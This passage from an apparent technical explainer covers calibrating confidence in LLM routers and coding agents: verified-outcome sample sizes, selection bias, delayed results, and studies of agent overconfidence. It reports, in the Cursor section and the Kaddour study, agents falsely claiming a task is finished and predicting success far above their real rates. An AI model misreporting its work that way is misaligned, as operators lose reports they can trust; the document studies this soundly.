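Suppose decisions with a confidence of 0.9 succeed only 80 percent of the time. If a log has 35 of these decisions and exactly 28 succeeded, the Wilson interval just excludes 0.9. But the number of successes varies by chance, and a log of that size would reveal the gap only slightly more than half the time. For about a four-in-five chance of seeing it, the usual approximation is

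n = [(1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(r(1 − r))) / (p − r)]²

where p is the stated confidence and r the true success rate.

| Stated confidence | True success rate | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 86 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 137 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 172 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 194 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 316 |

By this standard, the shop's log of 200 decisions is small. Its 80 decisions at 0.95 and 50 at 0.85 are enough to show that those scores are too high. The apparent underconfidence at 0.45 and 0.25 is based on only 20 decisions at each score and could be chance.

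An operator who checks many bins will also see false alarms. If a perfectly calibrated router has ten bins and the operator flags any bin whose 95 percent interval excludes its stated confidence, the operator will flag at least one bin in about 40 percent of reports.

### Failures get more attention than successes

These sample sizes are valid only if the outcomes in the log are a fair sample. They often aren't, because customers report wrong refunds but not correct ones.

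Suppose a router makes 100 decisions at a confidence of 0.9, and 80 succeed. If the operator checks all 20 failures but only a quarter of the successes, the log has 20 failures and 20 successes. The observed success rate is 50 percent, so the router looks overconfident by 40 percentage points when the true gap is 10.

The correction weights each checked decision by one divided by its chance of being checked. The 20 successes count four times each and the 20 failures once, which gives 80 successes in 100 decisions. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) describes the same kind of reweighting for medical datasets that over-represent some patients.

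The shop can't know a decision's outcome before checking it, so it needs a rule that sets each decision's chance of being checked in advance. It could check every decision that draws a complaint and a random quarter of the rest. Suppose 12 of the 20 failures draw complaints. The other 88 decisions include 8 failures, and a typical random quarter holds 20 successes and 2 failures. Counting each sampled decision four times gives 80 successes and 8 failures, and the 12 failures that drew complaints bring the total to 20. The estimated success rate is therefore correct at 80 percent, even though six failures were never checked. The estimate is less precise than one from a full check, because one more failure among the 22 sampled decisions would lower it to 76 percent.

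An operator should log each case's chance of being checked along with its outcome, because guessing that chance afterwards is much riskier. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) simulated a medical prediction problem in which only some patients were tested. Weights estimated from the recorded feature alone did not change the model's performance. Weights based on the true testing policy, which also depended on another factor, raised AUROC to 0.638 from below 0.5, where the model had ranked patients in the wrong order.

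### Outcome signals in large deployed routers

Operators with millions of users can't check many outcomes by hand, so they use signals they can collect automatically. The coding tool Cursor infers success from what the user does next, treating a move to another task as a positive signal and a correction as a negative one. *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task* (O'Keefe and Volkov) describes a predictor trained on this signal. The requests it rated most likely to succeed got a positive signal 96 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for those it rated least likely. The predictor's score therefore ranks requests usefully, though these two figures don't establish whether it is calibrated.

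A user who moves on may not have noticed the mistake, which is most likely when an agent falsely reports that it has finished. Cursor also tracks how much of the agent's code remains in the codebase over time. That signal can catch errors the user missed at first, but it takes longer to arrive. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router that chose between GPT-5's fast and reasoning models learned from when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

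*HyDRA* (Garg, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes how GitHub Copilot, another coding tool, used a judging model to help teach its router when a stronger model adds value. For queries that didn't depend on a user's files, about a third of the total, a cheap model and a strong one both answered, and the judge scored the two answers. Most other queries got a default label that favoured stronger models. The judge's agreement with human labels was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also reports a two-week trial with nearly a million users in each group, in which the rate of errors per turn was 17.7 percent lower with the new router than with the old one. Such a trial is good evidence about the router as a whole, but it doesn't test whether a particular confidence score matches a success rate.

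If an operator knows how often a judge is wrong, the observed success rate can be corrected. Suppose a judge passes 90 percent of real successes and 30 percent of failures. When 80 percent of tasks succeed, it passes 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 percent. The operator recovers the true rate with

(0.78 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.80

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses this kind of correction to estimate ECE without any true labels for the decisions being assessed. Error in the estimate then comes from three sources, which are the bins, the sample size, and uncertainty about the judge's error rates. The calculation is also valid only if those error rates are the same at every level of confidence. It becomes unreliable as the two pass rates approach each other, because the divisor approaches zero. The judges in Advani's study were barely better than chance, so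 they would be almost useless even after correction.

### Results from the route not taken

Even a perfect check covers only the route that ran. If the small model handles a request, the log doesn't show whether the large model would have done better. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) explains that simple comparisons between models in a router's log are misleading because the router's past choices determined which requests each model received. If the large model gets only hard requests, it can have a lower success rate than the small one and still be better at every kind of task.

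The shop can fill the gap by running both models on a small random sample of requests. Suppose the small model answers every request at a cost of 1, and the shop escalates 20 percent to a large model that costs 20, for an average of 5 per request. Running the large model on a random 2 percent of requests, whatever the router decides, adds 0.02 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.32 per request, or about 6 percent of the bill. The factor of 0.8 excludes requests the router would have escalated anyway. Out of 10,000 requests, the sample contains 200 with results from both models. If the large model corrects the small one on 30 of them, the estimated rate of useful escalation is 15 percent, with an interval from 11 to 21 percent. If the shop verifies all 200, it also gets a calibration curve that needs no weighting.

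Some tasks, such as issuing a real refund, can't run twice. For these, the shop can choose the model at random for a few requests and compare the models' average success rates, but it won't learn which individual requests both models would have failed.

Old logs are an especially poor substitute when a router changes models partway through a task. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, stopped software-repair agents at 30 or 70 percent of a run, restored the files and the conversation, and let another model continue. After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the logged one in about three quarters of cases. When the original model continued instead, its first action differed in 6 or 35 percent of cases, depending on the model. Gonuguntla then predicted each switch's outcome from the second model's own logged run. The predictions were correct at least 97 percent of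 the time, but only because nearly every run failed. They missed all three successes and included two that didn't happen. These five errors, from two small models, are weak evidence about how often such predictions fail, but the difference in actions is large and consistent.

Research on routing with partial feedback examines how routers can learn from incomplete logs. In *OrcaRouter*, Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained routers for a pool of ten models, revealing only the chosen model's result on each prompt. These routers scored 69.8 to 70.7 on a benchmark that combines accuracy and cost, about the same as always using the best single model (70.3). A router trained first on prompts with all ten results, then on single results, scored 72.1. Routers fitted to all the results on the benchmark's own prompts scored 73.5 to 74.1, which is a ceiling because no operator has those results in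 advance. The training prompts differed, so the feedback may not explain the whole gap.

Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, study how to choose which prompts to check when the number of checks is fixed. Their method looks back over past prompts and checks the ones that add the most information about the models. They prove an upper limit on the quality lost through bad routing. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of checks, so halving it takes four times as many checks. With four models, seeing only the chosen model's result doubles the limit. Picking informative prompts is sensible for training a router, but it makes the checked requests unrepresentative, so an operator still needs a random sample for the calibration curve.

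Other methods substitute weaker signals for missing verified outcomes. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) uses predicted results for models that didn't run, and *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (2025) sends each query to two models and records which answer is preferred. Both can help a router learn, but a calibration log shouldn't record a prediction or a preference as a success.

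### Late results, new models and changing traffic

Delays can distort a log as badly as selective checking. If customers complain about a wrong refund within two days, but the shop counts a refund as correct only after 14 days without a complaint, a report on the last seven days would contain failures but no successes. The shop should leave out any decision less than 14 days old, including those that have already failed. Bernstein's documented report command has an option for the start of the period but none for the end, so the operator would have to filter the file first.

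A new model version can invalidate older outcomes without a visible change in the log. Bernstein's sample bandit records use names such as "sonnet", which don't identify a version, and its ledger averages all rows. Suppose a model has 360 successes in 400 tasks when its developer releases a worse version under the same name, and the new version succeeds on 70 of its first 100 tasks. The ledger's average falls only from 90 to 86 percent. The new rows alone give 70 percent, with an interval of 60 to 78 percent, which is enough to show that the old figure no longer applies. The ledger stores a time for each row, so an operator could start a fresh count at each release.

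Calibration can also drift when no model has changed, because the mix of tasks can change. Suppose that at a confidence of 0.9, refunds succeed 95 percent of the time and address changes 75 percent. If three quarters of the traffic is refunds, the overall success rate is 90 percent and the score looks well calibrated. If the mix reverses, the rate falls to 80 percent. Separate curves for the two task types would show both errors before the traffic shifts.

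But separate curves need far more data. Five task types with four confidence bands each, at about 140 verified outcomes per band, would take 2,800 outcomes. A team that checks 200 decisions a week would need 14 weeks. Microsoft added 18 models to its router in roughly that time, between August and November 2026, according to its *Model router in Foundry Models*. GitHub Copilot's router gained six models and lost three in four months. Garg and colleagues didn't have to retrain the router, because it predicts what a query requires and looks up each model's abilities in a separate file. But the success rate at a given score can still change when the models change.

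With so little time between changes, the shop can't wait to collect enough outcomes in every confidence band. It can fit Platt scaling to recent outcomes for each common task type, since estimating two parameters takes less data than estimating a whole curve. It can pool the rare types until each has enough outcomes of its own. When a new model arrives, the shop can raise the share of random checks for the first few weeks and send more of that model's work to review until it has enough new outcomes to set a threshold.

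## Coding agents that predict whether their patches work

Collecting verified outcomes is much faster when a program can grade the work. A program can grade a coding agent's patch, a set of changes to existing code, by running tests on it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used such tests to check agents' predictions about their own patches. After finishing a patch, agents predicted an average 61 to 77 percent chance that it worked, depending on the model, but they solved 22 to 35 percent of the tasks.

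The February 2026 study covers three models from late 2025. Each model attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. A patch counted as working if it passed tests that the agents never saw.

A separate agent, built on the same model as the coding agent, made each prediction. Before the coding agent started, the predicting agent could see the task and the existing code. During the run, it could also see the work so far, and afterwards it reviewed the finished patch. It could read files but couldn't run any code. In a variant of the final review, it had instructions to look for bugs before giving a probability.

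| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean prediction before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean prediction after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean prediction after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Brier score before the work | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score after the work | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score after looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
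| Brier score of a constant forecast | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The last row is calculated from the success rates. No model beat its constant forecast at any of these stages, so an operator who needed probabilities would have done better to use each model's average success rate than its predictions.

### The two error rates when most tasks fail

Across all models and methods, 62 percent of the predictions on failed tasks were at least 0.7 (the false-confidence rate), and 11 percent of the predictions on solved tasks were below 0.3 (the false-uncertainty rate). Kaddour and colleagues conclude that agents are 5.5 times as likely to be confident about a task they fail as to doubt one they solve.

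The mistakes are even more lopsided in absolute numbers, because the three models succeeded on only 84 of their 300 attempts. With one prediction per attempt, the two rates imply about 134 confident predictions on failures and 9 doubtful ones on successes, a ratio of more than 14 to 1. That leaves at most 75 successes with a confident prediction (0.7 or more), so at most 75 of 209 confident predictions, or 36 percent, were correct.

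The low false-uncertainty rate doesn't count in the agents' favour, though, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have a high one. A forecaster who gave each model's overall success rate as the forecast for every task would be perfectly calibrated. The forecasts for Gemini and Claude would be 0.22 and 0.27, both under the lower cut-off, so the false-uncertainty rate for them would be 100 percent and the false-confidence rate zero. For GPT, the forecast would be 0.35 and both rates would be zero.

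The cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 are equally far from 0.5, but the average success rate was 28 percent, so even a prediction of 0.3 is slightly optimistic on these tasks. If the models had solved 70 percent of the tasks, the same cut-offs would have favoured the opposite mistake. The ratio of 5.5 therefore depends on how hard the benchmark is as well as on the agents. The gap between mean prediction and success rate is better evidence of overconfidence because it doesn't depend on a cut-off.

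### Failures that may be the tests' fault

Some of the patches that failed may have been correct, because tests can demand details that the task description leaves open, such as the exact wording of an error message. To find such tests, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read the description and tests of all 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks (*Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, 2026). Both models flagged 35 percent of the tasks. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified, the pair caught 89 percent of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the sound ones. An OpenAI audit found serious faults of several kinds in 27 percent of the public tasks by an automated method and in 34 percent by human review.

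Aggarwal and Hu also loosened the strict tests in an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. Sixty-one percent of the patches passed.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose 35 of the 100 tasks had overly strict tests, every model failed all 35, and 61 percent of those patches were actually correct. Each model would gain about 21 successes, raising the success rates to 56 percent for GPT, 43 percent for Gemini and 48 percent for Claude. The mean predictions made after the work would still be too high by 17, 34 and 13 points, respectively. Strict tests could therefore account for a good part of the measured overconfidence, but probably not all of it. Tests that are too weak have the opposite effect because they pass incorrect patches.

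### What asking for bugs changes

After an ordinary review, 72 percent of the predictions on failed tasks were at least 0.7. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs cut this share to 45 percent and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

One failed patch added a single line so that a library catalogue would return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer judged the change plausible and gave it an 85 percent chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch a 25 percent chance.

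A false-confidence rate can also fall when the reviewer is no better at telling good patches from bad ones. Subtracting 0.12 from every prediction, for example, would push any prediction of at least 0.70 but less than 0.82 below the cut-off, whether the patch was good or bad. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared the average drop in predictions on solved tasks with the drop on failed ones.

| | Drop on solved tasks | Drop on failed tasks | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, looking for bugs |
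|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT's predictions fell by almost the same amount for successful and failed tasks, so the new prompt did not make it better at telling them apart. Gemini's and Claude's fell more for the failures, which suggests that those reviewers found real faults. But with only 22 and 27 successes to compare, chance could explain both differences (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

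If looking for bugs only lowers GPT's scores, recalibrating its ordinary reviews should work just as well. Kaddour and colleagues report that Platt scaling of those reviews gave an ECE of 0.01, against 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. But they mention no held-out tasks, so they probably fitted the scaling and measured its ECE on the same 100 outcomes. Platt scaling makes the mean prediction equal the success rate on the data used for the fit. With an AUROC of only 0.58, it would also pull most predictions close to that rate, 0.35, which almost guarantees an ECE near zero. On 100 new tasks, even a forecast equal to the true success rate would differ from the observed rate by about four percentage points on average. The equal drops in GPT's scores are better evidence that the bug-hunting prompt only made it more cautious.

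### Predictions made before seeing the patch

Predictions made before the work distinguished successful patches from failed ones slightly better than the ordinary reviews afterward did, although the reviewers had more information. AUROC was 0.62 before the work and 0.58 after it for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. The intervals are too wide to establish a difference. Claude's, for example, run from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it.

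Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. Before starting a task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the agent estimated a 45 percent chance of success because the solution needed an exact internal name that would be hard to find. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewer estimated 82 percent, and the patch failed. Overly strict tests could produce the same pattern. A reviewer may be right that a patch solves the stated problem but be marked wrong because the tests require an unstated detail, whereas an estimate made from the task description may reflect how vague the description is.

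*Confidence Comes from Experience*, from September 2026, reports much better results for predictions made after the model had written its patch. On about 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.76 for Qwen3.5, 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.83 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The setting was easier because each model wrote its patch in a single call, and the two strongest models solved nearly 60 percent of the tasks. Still, a model's stated confidence in its finished patch can help predict whether the patch works, so the near-chance results from February may not apply to other models and tasks.

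### Confidence during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also collected predictions a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. Each cell gives the mean prediction, followed by the AUROC.

| Share of the run completed | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| 50% | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| 75% | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |

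Confidence fell during the work on both successful and failed tasks, and the averages for the two groups stayed within five points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points). Stopping Claude's runs when confidence dropped would have been about as likely to stop a good run as a bad one.

Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) was lowest, at 0.19, halfway through the run, because its falling predictions had come closer to the 27 percent success rate. Its AUROC at that point was only 0.52, so its predictions were barely better than chance at separating patches that worked from those that failed. By the three-quarter mark the predictions were too low, yet estimates from reviews of the finished patches averaged 61 percent. A threshold chosen for one stage of the work may therefore not suit another.

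In web research, an agent's stated confidence becomes a good predictor of correctness only at the very end. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models from 2025 and 2026 on questions that can take dozens of searches. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of at most 0.60 halfway through a run, still below 0.70 at 90 percent of the run, and 0.85 with the final answer. The agents often switched lines of search, on average 8.5 times per run on the hardest set of web questions, so an early score often applied to a line that the agent later dropped. Final scores may have been so much better in research than in the coding study because a research agent can check its final answer against every clue in the question, while the reviewers in the coding study couldn't run anything. Li and colleagues also found that restarting finished runs that ended with low confidence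 worked better than intervening partway through.

### Mistaking run length for foresight

Long runs fail more often than short ones on many benchmarks, which can make confidence look predictive when it isn't. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, recorded GPT-5.1's confidence at every step of simulated household tasks. Multiplying these values gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the prompt. Multiplying random numbers, one per step, gave 0.92 to 0.94, and dividing 1 by the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99.

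Training can teach a model to predict whether its run will succeed, but step number and output length explain part of this ability. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, October 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, to state at each step the probability that the whole run would succeed, with the highest reward when the stated probabilities matched the final outcomes. On recorded runs in three environments, AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. A simple predictor using only step number and output length scored between 0.79 and 0.86. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained model's AUROC was still 0.63 to 0.81, so its predictions contained some further information.

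Hathidara then trained the agent on live household tasks and compared several attempts at each one. The agent learned to predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Predicting which tasks will fail is enough for a router that chooses a model before the work starts, but a router that decides whether to abandon a run needs to tell good attempts from bad ones.

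Matsnev's main experiment, from June 2026, used five sets of shopping, household and website tasks. In two of the sets, half the tasks lacked a necessary detail. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five sets with all three prompts, and its ECEs ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, so overconfidence isn't limited to code. With Matsnev's own prompt, the model rates its confidence in the next action separately from how incomplete the request is. The distinction is useful for routing because a larger model can't guess what colour of shirt the customer wants, so the agent has to ask. GPT-5.1 asked in 48 percent of the incomplete household tasks but only 11 percent of the incomplete shopping tasks.

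### Calibrating from the record of a whole run

An operator can also ignore the agent's own estimate and fit a calibrator to records of its runs. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) presents Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which computes 48 features from the token probabilities of every step. The features describe how certainty changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its level at the start and end, and the length of the run. A logistic regression turns them into a probability of success and is small enough that it can learn from a few hundred labelled runs.

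In the January 2026 results, HTC's ECE on Humanity's Last Exam was 0.03, compared with 0.66 for stated confidence. Its AUROC was only slightly higher (0.64 versus 0.61), so most of the improvement came from lowering the scores to match a low success rate. Temperature scaling of the final step's token probabilities left an ECE of 0.44, probably because it can't move a score across 0.5. Platt scaling would have been a fairer comparison. HTC improved ranking more on two other question sets, raising AUROC from 0.66 to 0.75 and from 0.59 to 0.71.

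In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested HTC on interactive coding tasks in September 2026, using three small models from 2023 and 2024. They scored every run with a calibrator fitted on other runs. HTC's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.80 over nine combinations of model and task type. Two methods that read the model's internal activations did better in all nine. The stronger one averages the activations at the end of each action, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. For one model on shell commands, HTC had a Brier score of 0.221, which was worse than the 0.211 a constant forecast would get.

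The method in *Confidence Comes from Experience* looks up 50 past tasks with similar descriptions and similar stated confidence, and calculates the fraction that succeeded. The model then reads those records and states a revised confidence, which is averaged with the success rate to give the final score. This is a finer version of Bernstein's ledger, which averages all of a model's tasks in a role. On SWE-bench Verified, the method cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's ECE from 0.50 to 0.15 and raised its AUROC from 0.70 to 0.78, but it hardly changed either measure for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The past outcomes have to come from an independent check, because the method did worse when the model graded its own past work than when it had no outcomes at all.

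### Scoring a stream of predictions

An agent that states its confidence at every step produces a stream of predictions about one outcome. In *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Raghu, Pandey and Pandey argued that a stream can score well on the usual measures even when its values are badly wrong. AUROC and ECE have the same weaknesses here as with single scores. Many evaluations also score only the stream's last, lowest or average value, which can hide errors at individual steps.

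Scoring the average of an agent's predictions can even reward exaggeration. Suppose an agent's true chance of success is 50 percent at first and 90 percent once it has found the faulty line. Accurate predictions average 0.7. If the agent predicts 1.0 at the second step, the average rises to 0.75, which has a better expected Brier score because it is closer to 0.9.

The remedy in the full paper, *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026), is to score each step's prediction against the final outcome with a proper scoring rule and add the scores with fixed weights. The expected total is best only when every prediction equals the true probability of success at that step.

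They tested this on 201 simulated customer-service tasks with Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model that nearly always stated 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Platt scaling, fitted and tested on different tasks, changed AUROC by only 0.01 but improved the new score by 5.67. The score was logarithmic, so a failed task given 0.95 confidence of success has a penalty of 3.0, and one given 1.00 has an infinite penalty unless the software sets a limit. An average improvement of more than 5 must come largely from predictions at or near 1.00, so its size depends on that limit and should be treated with some caution. After scaling, the predictions were better calibrated but beat a constant forecast by just 0.008, so they gave the operator almost no help in choosing which runs to trust.

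Raghu and colleagues also warn against leaving out runs that hit a step limit. In a shopping benchmark, 145 of 308 usable runs ended this way. They were three times as long as the completed runs, yet average confidence in the two groups differed by less than one point. For a router, a run that reaches the limit without an answer is a failure, and the log should record it as one.

### Newer models and higher success rates

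*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) repeated the test of predictions made before the work, this time on command-line tasks. It compared two 9-billion-parameter models with GLM-5.2, a much larger open model from 2026. Each model made its prediction from the task description alone and then attempted the task 32 times, which gives a much better estimate of its true success rate than one attempt.

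| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on 100 easier tasks | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| Overconfidence on those tasks, in points | 13 | 22 | 38 |
| Success rate on 89 harder tasks | 62% | 32% | 22% |
| Overconfidence on those tasks, in points | 15 | 24 | 41 |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident model, but on the easier tasks its Brier score of 0.21 was slightly worse than the 0.20 of a constant forecast. On one of the harder tasks, both GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88 percent chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, so comparing their stated confidence would not have helped a router choose GLM-5.2.

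If the February study were repeated on models from the second half of 2026, success rates would be much higher. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on the public SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 23 to 80 percent in eight months. Agents that solved 80 percent of the tasks and still predicted a 77 percent success rate on average would look well calibrated, even if their predictions were no better at separating working patches from broken ones. If the false-confidence rate stayed at 62 percent, about 12 of the 20 failures in every 100 tasks would still have a prediction of 0.7 or more.

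## Why test results and other direct evidence outrank a calibrated score

The agents that reviewed patches for Kaddour and colleagues could read the code but couldn't run it. Suppose a router has a calibrated confidence of 0.90 in a patch and runs a test, which the patch fails. The score and the test result can both be right. Calibration means that 90 percent of all patches scored 0.90 work, but far fewer may work among the ones that failed the test.

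Suppose the test fails on 5 percent of correct patches and 70 percent of wrong ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 patches scored 0.90.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test fails | 45 | 70 | 115 | 39% |
| Test passes | 855 | 30 | 885 | 97% |
| All patches | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |

The score is still calibrated, because 900 of the 1,000 patches are correct. The fact that only 39 percent of the patches that failed their tests are correct doesn't show that the score is overconfident. But once a patch's test result is known, 0.90 is no longer the best estimate of the probability that the patch is correct.

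Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result if correct) / P(result if wrong)

The odds that the answer is correct start at 9 to 1. A failure multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.70, or 1/14, and a pass multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2. Failing this test is therefore much stronger evidence than passing it.

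For a patch to have a 90 percent chance of being correct after a test failure, its calibrated confidence beforehand must have been about 0.992. A patch that started at 0.98 would fall to 0.78. Few operators can vouch for a score that precisely, because telling 0.98 from 0.992 takes about 600 verified outcomes at that score, according to the sample-size formula for calibration logs.

The calculation assumes that the test's two error rates hold among patches scored 0.90. They may not, because a wrong patch with a high score may contain a subtle fault that the test also misses. An operator with enough records can avoid the assumption by looking up past patches with similar scores that failed the test and counting how many were correct. If the score already reflects the test result, applying the update again would count the same evidence twice.

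### Why more information lowers the expected Brier score

A calibrated forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.090 for the patches scored 0.90. With the test result, it falls to

0.115 × 0.391 × 0.609 + 0.885 × 0.966 × 0.034 = 0.056

Any check has this effect if the update is right. Suppose a check splits a group with success rate p into two parts that hold shares w₁ and w₂ of the decisions and have success rates p₁ and p₂. The weighted average of p₁ and p₂ must equal p, and a little algebra gives

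p(1 − p) − [w₁p₁(1 − p₁) + w₂p₂(1 − p₂)] = w₁(p₁ − p)² + w₂(p₂ − p)²

The left side is the improvement in the expected Brier score. The right side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if the check doesn't separate successes from failures at all. This sum is the resolution term of Murphy's decomposition, calculated within a single score, and it comes to 0.034 in the example. Failed tests are only 11.5 percent of the total but account for nearly nine tenths of the improvement.

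Statisticians call this quality "refinement", which Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg distinguished from calibration in 1983. By their definition, one calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if the first one's forecasts are enough to produce the second one's, without any further knowledge of the outcomes. A router that knows the test result can get back to 0.90 by ignoring it, but it couldn't work out from the score alone which patches belong at 0.39 and which at 0.97.

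The forecasts improve only on average, and the 45 correct patches that fail the test get a worse forecast than before. Even the average improvement isn't guaranteed if the operator has the test's error rates wrong. Suppose 30 percent of correct patches fail the test, but the operator assumes 5 percent and lowers the confidence to 0.39 after each failure. The expected Brier score rises to 0.139, which is worse than running no test. With the true error rate, the confidence after a failure should be 0.79, and the expected score falls to 0.084.

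### Checks that can't be wrong

Some failed checks are conclusive. If a task requires a report file and the file doesn't exist, the task hasn't succeeded. Every correct run has the file, so its absence multiplies the odds of success by zero and reduces any confidence below 1 to zero.

Finding the file is much weaker evidence, because the file may be empty or contain the wrong report. If 40 percent of failed runs leave no file, finding one raises a confidence of 0.90 only to 0.94.

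Even a missing file proves that a task failed only if the task required the file and the check ran at the right time. The program in the file-copying study by Orzechowski and colleagues kept checking for the file for thirty seconds. Similarly, a refund has failed if the payment system reports rejecting it, but it may still have gone through if the connection times out.

A check's tiny error rate makes little difference at ordinary levels of confidence. Suppose a check catches every failure and raises a false alarm on one success in a thousand. When an output fails the check, a calibrated confidence of 0.90 drops below 0.01. A calibrated confidence of 0.999 would drop only to 0.50, so in principle an extremely reliable score can still carry weight against an extremely reliable check.

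### Web search and code execution

Agents don't always weigh feedback by how much it proves. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, changed when it could search a text collection for factual questions or run Python code for mathematics problems. They compared the model without a tool, the model with instructions for using the tool, and a version trained by reinforcement learning to use it.

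The table shows each version's average confidence in its wrong answers, followed by its accuracy on the whole set of questions. The average covers only the questions that all three versions got wrong, so that the versions are compared on the same questions.

| Question set | Tool | No tool | Tool with instructions | Tool with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.88, 16% | 0.90, 34% | 0.95, 43% |
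| HotpotQA | Search | 0.86, 19% | 0.91, 22% | 0.97, 27% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.97, 12% | 0.92, 4% | 0.87, 18% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.97, 16% | 0.90, 6% | 0.88, 20% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.97, 63% | 0.91, 49% | 0.89, 77% |

Search made the model more confident in its errors on both sets, and code made it less confident on all three. The differences between the version without a tool and the trained version were statistically significant.

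They are also modest. After training, the model that could run code still gave its wrong answers a confidence of almost 0.9, and its ECE on both AIME sets was about 0.69. Search did not necessarily make calibration worse overall, because it also made the model right more often. On Natural Questions, the trained search agent had an ECE of 0.53. Without search, confidence was near 0.88 and accuracy was 16 percent, which implies a gap of about 0.72. On HotpotQA, the gap estimated the same way was 0.67 without search, and the measured ECE with search was 0.70.

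Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often stops with an error message, a clear sign that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question, and the agent seems to become confident just because it has searched.

Feedback is useful only if right and wrong answers tend to produce different feedback. Suppose a search returns passages that seem to support the answer for 95 percent of right answers and 80 percent of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, finding such passages should raise a confidence of 0.50 only to 0.54. Now suppose code crashes for 5 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. A crash should lower a confidence of 0.50 to 0.11, while a clean run should raise it only to 0.61, because a program can run without crashing and still compute the wrong thing.

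This explanation fits the results, but the experiment can't confirm it. The search questions were factual and the code questions mathematical, so the kind of task changed along with the tool. The model's confidence in mathematics was also already 0.97 without a tool, which left little room for it to rise.

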